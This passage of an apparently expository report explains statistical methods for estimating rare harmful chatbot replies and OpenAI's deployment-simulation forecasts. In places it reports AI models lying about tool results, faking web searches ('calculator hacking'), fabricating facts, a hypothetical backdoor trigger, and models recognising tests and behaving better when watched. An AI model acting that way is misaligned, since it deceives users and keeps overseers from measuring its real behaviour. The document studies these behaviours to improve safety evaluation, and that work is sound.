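Clustering weakens the limit further. Suppose the 520 replies came from 52 request templates with ten variants each. A rough correction is to divide 520 by the design effect and put the result into the formula. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint by Bandana Kaur, recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each family of prompts has its own harm rate drawn from a beta distribution. The two methods give these limits:

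| Correlation within a family | Limit from the design effect | Limit from the beta-binomial model | Harmful replies per million at the beta-binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.82% | 8,200 |
| 0.74 (Qiu's estimate for maths templates) | 4.3% | 3.1% | 31,000 |
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 56,000 |

When a test finds no harm, all its scores are identical, so the developer can't use them to estimate the correlation and tell which row applies. The developer has to either use the correlation from a test that did find harm or report the last row.

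### What a clean red-team result proves

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. The preprint's arithmetic is simple, as Kaur acknowledges, and easy to check, but Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them.

Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two hypotheses. Under "elevated risk" the harm rate is $p_u$, and under "acceptable risk" it is a fraction $r$ of that, usually half. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean test is under each:

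$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r\,p_u}\right)^{n}.$$

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, so a 50% prior chance of elevated risk falls to about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same prior chance falls only to 44%.

Kaur then works out how many independent clean trials each kind of claim requires:

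| Claim | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of elevated risk halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the preprint's eight test suites has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to support every claim about a rate of 1 in 100 but none about a rate of 1 in 10,000.

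If no one can run more than 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that no feasible benchmark is informative below this rate, and that developers should look for other kinds of evidence. The threshold depends heavily on what counts as feasible and informative. Requiring a tenfold shift in the odds raises it to about 4.6 in 100,000, while allowing a million trials lowers it by a factor of ten. Grading a million replies may be affordable, since Messing paid about $12 for 50,760 labels from grader models. Writing a million independent prompts is probably harder.

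By the same formula, ordinary benchmarks are more informative about common harms. If a harm rate is high enough that a test should find some cases, finding none is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. Even finding one harmful reply in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

Red-teamers who adapt their attacks can get much more evidence from each trial. Suppose a team's campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a model with elevated risk and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would succeed 85% of the time against the acceptable model too, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. These figures are illustrative, and a developer can measure the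 90% success rate only by running the campaign on a model known to produce the harm. A campaign of a hundred probes counts as one trial if each probe is chosen in light of the last. A failed campaign helps distinguish a model with elevated risk from an acceptable one, but it does not estimate how often ordinary users would receive harmful replies.

Published results often omit the figures needed for such calculations. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can therefore calculate an interval for the rate per prompt (0.33% to 3.09%) but not for the rate per response.

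### Oversampling risky inputs

A developer with a log of real requests can look harder where harm is likely. The method is as follows:

1. Give every request a risk score with a cheap classifier.
2. Divide the requests into groups, or strata, by score.
3. Label a random sample of replies from each stratum, taking a much larger share of the risky ones.
4. Divide the number of harmful replies found in each stratum by the share labelled, then add up the results.

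This applies the earlier idea of labelling every flagged reply to the requests themselves. Suppose the month has a million requests and the developer can afford 10,000 labels:

| Stratum | Requests | Labels | Harmful replies found | Weight of each | Estimated harmful replies in the month | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 20,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 4 | 40 | 68 |
| Low score | 980,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 196 | 0 | 587 |

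The estimate is 40 harmful replies per million. At that rate, a simple random sample of 10,000 would contain none about two thirds of the time. Without the weights, the ten harmful replies among 10,000 labels would suggest a rate of 1,000 per million, 25 times too high. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, also needed weights because it deliberately oversampled packages with scripts. Weighting lowered the share of packages with flaws from 38.7% to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that automated detection found in the full collection. Because those flaws are common, this agreement is weak evidence of how the method performs on rare harms.

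When harms are rare, the low-score stratum has the same zero-count problem. If none of the 5,000 replies labeled there are harmful, the stratum could still contain up to 587 harmful replies for the month, whereas a random sample of 10,000 replies with no harmful ones would have limited the whole month's total to about 300. Lowering the low-score limit to 40 would take about 71,000 labels. Without that many, the developer has to rely on outside evidence that the classifier misses few harmful requests.

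*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a poor classifier makes stratified estimates less efficient but does not bias them. The same is true of a poor grader in prediction-powered inference. Unbiased estimates are correct on average over many repeated samples, but the estimate from any one sample can still be far off. If a new jailbreak causes 100 harmful replies that all have low scores, the 5,000 labeled replies include none of them about 60% of the time, and the developer reports 40 harmful replies instead of 140. Otherwise, each one found adds 196 to the estimate.

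Evaluators can also vary the chance of selection continuously. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a daily sample from an online platform in which an item's chance of selection depends on its risk score and how many people saw it. Each item's weight is the inverse of that chance. Relying more on the risk score finds more violations, but if a few items have extreme scores, the weights become uneven and the effective sample size falls. New items without a score receive the day's median, which keeps them in the sample.

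When a computer generates the test inputs, the evaluator can also use early results to decide where to sample next. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for variants of school maths problems, where a small set of inputs causes a disproportionate share of failures. The method runs a few problems, shifts sampling towards the kinds that failed, and repeats. It then uses importance weights to correct for having oversampled those kinds.

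### Importance sampling

The importance weights used earlier to match a benchmark to real traffic can also correct for sampling that the evaluator has altered on purpose, a method called importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the ordinary probability of an input or reply $x$, $q(x)$ its probability under altered sampling, and $h(x)$ 1 if the result is harmful and 0 if not. For $k$ draws from $q$, the estimate is

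$$\hat h=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)\,.$$

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a particular request one time in 10,000. An altered version gives the same harmful replies half the time, and each one is 5,000 times as likely as before. In a sample of 500 replies from the altered version, about 250 are harmful. Counting each of these as 1/5,000 of a harmful reply gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original chatbot. The standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Sampling the original chatbot directly would take about five million replies to reach the same precision.

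**Searching for inputs.** In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) altered the inputs to estimate how often random text would make a language model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). Their models had one, two or four layers and were far smaller than any commercial chatbot. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

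One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses the model's gradients to find individual input tokens that seem to favour the target, and makes those tokens more likely. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time. Both were more accurate than two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal calculations. But if the search finds no input that triggers the target, the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens with the rarest targets. They also note that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to known true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

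In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and sampled unusual replies. They computed the average difference between a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and added it to the activations during generation, which made refusals less likely. To keep the altered model close to the original, they blended the two models' token probabilities and switched back to the original model after the first part of each reply. They chose the strength of each adjustment using a tenth of the prompts.

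Researchers tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Estimates from 1,000 altered replies per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and using altered replies required 10 to 20 times fewer samples across their experiments. Single answers can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 ordinary attempts.

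The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary replies contained no harm, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. Because rewording a request can change its probability of harm so much, the developer has to repeat the estimate over many prompts and weight them to match real use. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the grader's errors carry over into its estimates.

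The most serious failure occurs when the altered model produces some kinds of harmful reply often but others only rarely. Suppose harm takes two forms, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the alteration makes one common but leaves the other as rare as before. In about 97% of tests with 500 replies, the rare form never appears, and the developer reports 5 harms per 100,000 replies with a standard error of only 0.2, although the true rate is 10. In the other tests, a single reply of the rare form raises the estimate to about 205. These occasional overestimates offset the usual underestimates, so the method is unbiased on average.

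Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to control this problem by retraining the model's weights to make an event more likely, while penalising changes that move the model too far from the original. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, theirs needs no examples of the event to begin with. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting that was easiest to check, whether certain tokens appeared, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the rarest events, even with retraining included. But the errors were still large. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in ten million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

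Evaluators without access to a model's weights can estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, and generate variations with results at least as severe. They repeat this until they reach the target severity, then multiply the shares kept at each stage by the share of the final set that reaches the target. If they keep the worst tenth three times and a fifth of the final set reaches the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They used the method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate the probability of excessively long replies, a behaviour with a natural scale of severity. A binary label of "harmful" or "harmless" provides no such scale. Their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they warn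 against reading the results as rates in real use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Another approach is to extrapolate from the prompts that came closest to causing harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one reply to it shows a given behaviour. Even if no test reply is harmful, these probabilities differ between prompts, and the largest ones follow a pattern that can be extrapolated.

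Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests the form of that pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$\ln\frac1n \approx a\,\psi_n+b\,.$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to a larger $n$, and converts the extrapolated score back into a probability.

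Suppose the chatbot's developer tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and the riskiest has 1 in 10,000. In this example, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks $-\ln p$ by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2 and then to 6.1 and 4.1. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. Averaging over the whole fitted curve gives 1.3 harmful replies per million uses, and more than 90% of that comes from prompts riskier than the top one in 1,000. Almost the entire estimate depends on the extrapolated part of the line. If the riskiest tested prompt had a probability of 3 in 10,000 instead of 1, the average would rise to 4.6 per million. (Fitting ten points instead of two, as Jones and colleagues do, makes the line less sensitive to any one prompt.)

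Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the sampled prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

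Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is lower than the probability that the model gives some harmful reply. In a smaller experiment that sampled full replies and searched them for a keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Sampling at that scale takes a lot of compute, which importance sampling could reduce.

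The forecasts come without uncertainty intervals, and ten prompts may be too few to show the true shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, for instance by adapting their attacks to the new model.

### Failures that no sampled input can trigger

Suppose the chatbot gives poison instructions if and only if a request contains a certain 12-character code. No test prompt contains the code, but one real request in 100,000 does, so a million real requests produce about ten harmful replies.

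Oversampling can only change how often the developer selects prompts that lack the code. Sampling altered replies to those prompts correctly estimates that their chance of harm is close to zero. A search over inputs could reach the code, but a nearly correct code has no effect, so near misses can't guide the search. Extreme-value extrapolation fits a curve to the riskiest prompts without the code, and prompts with the code don't lie on it. In the earlier formula for untested kinds of use, all these methods estimate the harm rate in covered traffic and leave the rate in uncovered traffic unknown.

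Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton hope that methods based on a model's internal calculations will eventually allow similar reasoning about harmful behaviour. Their method treats two parts of the model's final activations as independent and recombines them to create many artificial cases. It did worse than searching for inputs, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

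The trigger could also be a sign that the model is in real use rather than in a test. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input a nonzero probability, and estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour over it. No one has shown that this works on a large model. After release, a random sample of traffic can include the trigger, but if it appears in one request in 100,000, the developer would have to grade about 300,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

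## Predicting deployment rates by replaying real conversations

Before releasing a new model, a developer has no traffic from it to grade, but usually has plenty from the model it will replace. The developer can have the new model privately answer the messages users sent to the old one, then count the harmful replies. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it to forecast the behaviour of three ChatGPT models, then compared the forecasts with the rates they measured in real use.

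### How a simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and add them to the list.
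4. Fix the grader's instructions for every kind on the list, and measure how often each occurs.
5. After the release, run the same grader with the same instructions on the new model's real replies, and compare.

Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate at which model $X$ misbehaves when it answers conversations from the period when model $Y$ was deployed, and let $r(X)$ be its rate in its own real use. The forecast of $r(X)$ is $r(X\to Y)$. It needs no weights because a random sample of messages already has the mix of recent traffic. Every message has the same chance of selection, so the result is a rate per reply.

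Even if traffic stays the same, the simulation only approximates deployment, because the new model writes a single reply, the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model, and the user cannot react. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI staff, enterprise customers, the coding tool Codex and outside software that calls the models directly. Both the forecasts and the measured rates therefore describe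 only this filtered traffic. If people save their riskier requests for temporary chats, the rate across all of ChatGPT is higher than the measured one.

The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine include lying about what a tool returned and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Because the same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies, comparing their rates does not test the grader. If it misses half of the harmful replies in each set, the forecast can look perfect even though the true rate is twice the measured one.

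### The blinded forecast for GPT-5.4

The team ran the simulations of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were released. For GPT-5.4, it registered its forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the following day.

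The team compared the simulation with two other forecasting methods. The first assumed no change and used the previous model's real rates as the forecast. The second used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's benchmark of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The benchmark covers nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content, and the team converted its scores into rates with a formula fitted to earlier models.

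After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the registered rivals. A programming error had weakened the benchmark-based forecast. A copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Both corrections hurt the simulation's relative performance. Williams and colleagues give the results at each stage:

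| Forecasts | Better than no change | p-value | Better than the benchmark | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 kinds | 0.64 | 7 of 9 kinds | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, rivals corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation never significantly beat the assumption of no change. It beat the benchmark only with the April forecasts. The researchers say the final p-value should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

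The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, the difference between their scores for each kind of misbehaviour would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average difference that favours the simulation at least as strongly as the observed one. With nine kinds of misbehaviour there are 512 combinations, and 24 of them meet this condition, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

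### How the scoring rule affects the verdict

Each forecast received a score called the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. If $p$ is the forecast rate and $\theta$ the observed one, the score per reply is

$$\ell(p)=-\bigl[\theta\ln p+(1-\theta)\ln(1-p)\bigr]\,.$$

When rates are small, forecasting $p$ for a true rate of $\theta$ gives an expected log loss about $\theta\ln(\theta/p)-\theta+p$ higher than a perfect forecast would. For a given ratio $\theta/p$, this penalty is proportional to $\theta$, so the same proportional error is penalised more for a common misbehaviour than for a rare one. The simulation forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 322, about 2.5 times as high. It forecast 1.3 cases of extremism per 100,000, and the real figure was 4.6, about 3.5 times as high. The penalty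 for the first error was about 40 times as large as for the second, although the second was proportionally larger.

Three common kinds of misbehavior therefore largely determined how the simulation compared with the assumption of no change. The simulation was much less accurate than that assumption on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It offset about 60% of this shortfall by being more accurate on lying about tools, where it forecast 198 per 100,000, against a real rate of 207 and a previous rate of 65.

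Measuring errors as proportions weights the kinds differently. The root mean square of the natural logarithm of actual/forecast, over all 20 kinds, is 0.87 for the simulation and 0.76 for no change. The simulation does worse only because of calculator hacking, which it forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate. Without that kind, the errors are 0.56 for the simulation and 0.73 for no change. But a developer can't discard the worst forecast afterwards, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

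Typical errors were much smaller. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across the releases.

The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and real rates, over 60 combinations of release and kind of misbehaviour. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

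### Benchmark scores against real rates

The study includes something developers rarely publish, which is a benchmark score and a real rate for the same model and the same kind of harm. For GPT-5.4 they compare as follows:

| Kind of content | Unsafe replies on the benchmark | Per 100,000 replies in real use | Benchmark rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
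| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The benchmark rate is higher than the rate in real use in seven rows, as the benchmark's builders intended. But the ratio between the two rates differs twentyfold between violence and sexual content, so no single factor converts benchmark scores into real-world rates. A developer who worked out the factor from violence would predict 5 cases of sexual content per 100,000 replies, when the real number was 110. In the last two rows, the benchmark rate is zero, although the harm did occur in real use.

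The ranking of the benchmark scores is more informative than their levels. Across the nine kinds of harm, the rank correlation between benchmark score and real rate is 0.78, so kinds with higher scores tend to be more common.

A developer could instead use a separate factor for each kind, on the assumption that it stays the same from model to model. The team's benchmark-based forecast was a more flexible version of this. For each kind, it fitted

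$$\log(\text{real rate})=\alpha\,\log(\text{benchmark score})+\beta$$

to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Two unknowns and three data points leave little room to detect a bad fit. The score for non-violent wrongdoing then fell from 7.7% to 0.0%, and the formula predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The rate barely moved, from 13.2 to 11.4.

### Calling the direction of change

Many release decisions depend only on whether the new model will be better or worse than the last. Nine kinds of content across three releases give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13, and the benchmark in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was correct in 20 and the benchmark in 16.

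Three of the benchmark's six misses concern extremism, where every model scored 0.0%. The study counts these ties as wrong, which is fair because a tie gives the developer no warning, but a benchmark with more extremism prompts might have avoided the ties. In the 10 cases that don't involve extremism, the simulation was right 9 times and the benchmark 7 times.

Counting only large real changes also selects on the outcome. The same applies to the finding that the simulation was closer than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates moved at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. A forecast of no change is necessarily badly wrong when a rate changes a lot, and nobody knows before the release which rates will do so.

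A developer, by contrast, sees a large predicted change and has to decide whether to believe it. By the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The direction was right in 10 of those 12, and the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold in 7. Both errors in direction were for GPT-5.2. In one, the simulation predicted that violent wrongdoing would fall from 14.8 to 6.2 per 100,000, but the real rate rose from 19.7 to 24.9.

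### The spread of the forecast errors

The nine kinds of disallowed content provide a rough measure of how far a forecast of this sort is likely to be from the truth. All rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of content | Real rate | Simulation | No change | Benchmark-based | ln(real/simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 0.55 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | −0.40 |
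| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 0.18 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.44 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 | 0.18 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 0.00 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 0.44 |
| Root mean square log error | | 0.53 | 0.67 | about 1.6 | |

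An error of 0.53 on the log scale is a factor of 1.7. Extremism accounts for nearly two thirds of the sum of squared errors, and without it the simulation's error falls to 0.34, or a factor of 1.4. If the simulation drew about 200,000 replies, its extremism forecast is based on only two or three cases. With that many simulated replies and 700,000 real ones, counting noise alone would produce an error of about 0.22 for the other eight kinds.

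These nine errors are not independent. Six of the forecasts were too low and two too high, as one would expect if a single flaw in the simulation affected many kinds of violation. Adding up the nine kinds does not cancel such an error. The simulation predicted a total of 208 violations per 100,000 replies, and the real number was 274. Assuming no change gave 226, which was slightly closer, even though that assumption produced larger errors on individual kinds. This comparison matters to a developer who wants one average over all harms, although it comes from a single release.

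The developer can remove part of the shared error with data it already has. When the team simulated GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, the harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, compared with a real rate of 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. Doing this for all nine kinds reduces the root mean square error from 0.53 to 0.49, or from 0.34 to 0.26 if extremism is excluded. The registered forecasts did not include this adjustment, so it needs testing on another release.

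### Separating the environment from the traffic

A simulation can fail because the replay differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team could tell these apart by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{change in traffic}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{replay environment}}\,.$$

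The first factor compares the same model on old and new conversations, using the same replay software. The second compares the replay with real use on the same conversations. The two can have opposite effects and partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment therefore contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which is plausible for a misbehaviour that depends on a web browser. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was their use of different sampling software from the live product, which they have since corrected. Unlike changes in what users ask, faults of this kind can be fixed.

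For most kinds of misbehaviour, shifts in traffic made the predictions less inaccurate than one might have feared, but the releases were a few months apart and the models did broadly similar jobs. The researchers warn against assuming that old conversations would predict behaviour after a large jump in a model's capabilities.

Rates also changed while the same model was in service. They typically varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one deployment to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, so not all of the variation came from changes in what users did. Whatever its cause, the variation limits how accurate any forecast for a particular month can be. It is also a reason to replay the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a long period, as the study did.

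### Agents and new kinds of misbehaviour

Replaying is much harder when a model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files, and the files have usually changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. The team therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex.

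When the simulator had no extra help, a detector shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The detector's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the detector and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, and convincing simulated responses can still lead to the wrong rate of harm. Replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks did give rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

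The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. Misbehaviour at that rate would be expected about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The audit found nothing new, but this supports the hypothesis only if the automated search detects anything that occurs ten times. The only evidence that it does is one retrospective test on a simulation of GPT-5.1, where the search would have found calculator hacking, which was fairly common. For known kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages.

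### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors have no access to a company's logs, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older models. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

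*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined the same approach in more detail with five OpenAI models. The logarithms of predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Most of the error came from six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, such as claiming to be working in the background. Errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few tasks of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a greeting.

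External auditors also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the grader used to judge kinds of behavior such as fabricating facts. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for these kinds from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

WildChat can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag anything it considered misaligned. For 11 of the models, the resulting ranking almost matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that invents high-stakes scenarios (rank correlation 0.97). To explain the match, they suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also matters when stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failings. Neither ranking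 shows how often the models misbehave with their own users, since the other companies' real rates were not available for comparison.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test. A benchmark would then understate harm even with perfect labels and the right mix of prompts. The team looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as real or as a test. A monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend. Another looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how others will grade or oversee the model. Williams and colleagues report these rates:

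| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Its near-perfect record shows that the transcripts contain enough evidence to identify a test, but not that the model noticed it was being tested while it was working. The other two columns are closer to measuring whether the model noticed, but they reflect only what it wrote in its reasoning.

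The close match between real and simulated conversations is unsurprising, because GPT-5.2 was rewriting single replies in its own past conversations. A new model has to continue a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and this comparison did not test whether those replies reveal that the conversation is simulated.

Suppose the chatbot gives harmful replies to 10% of a set of prompts when it thinks they come from real users, and to 5% when it thinks they are a test. If it recognises 99% of test prompts and mistakes 5.4% of real conversations for tests, its rate of harmful replies will be 5.05% on the benchmark but 9.7% when real users send the same prompts.

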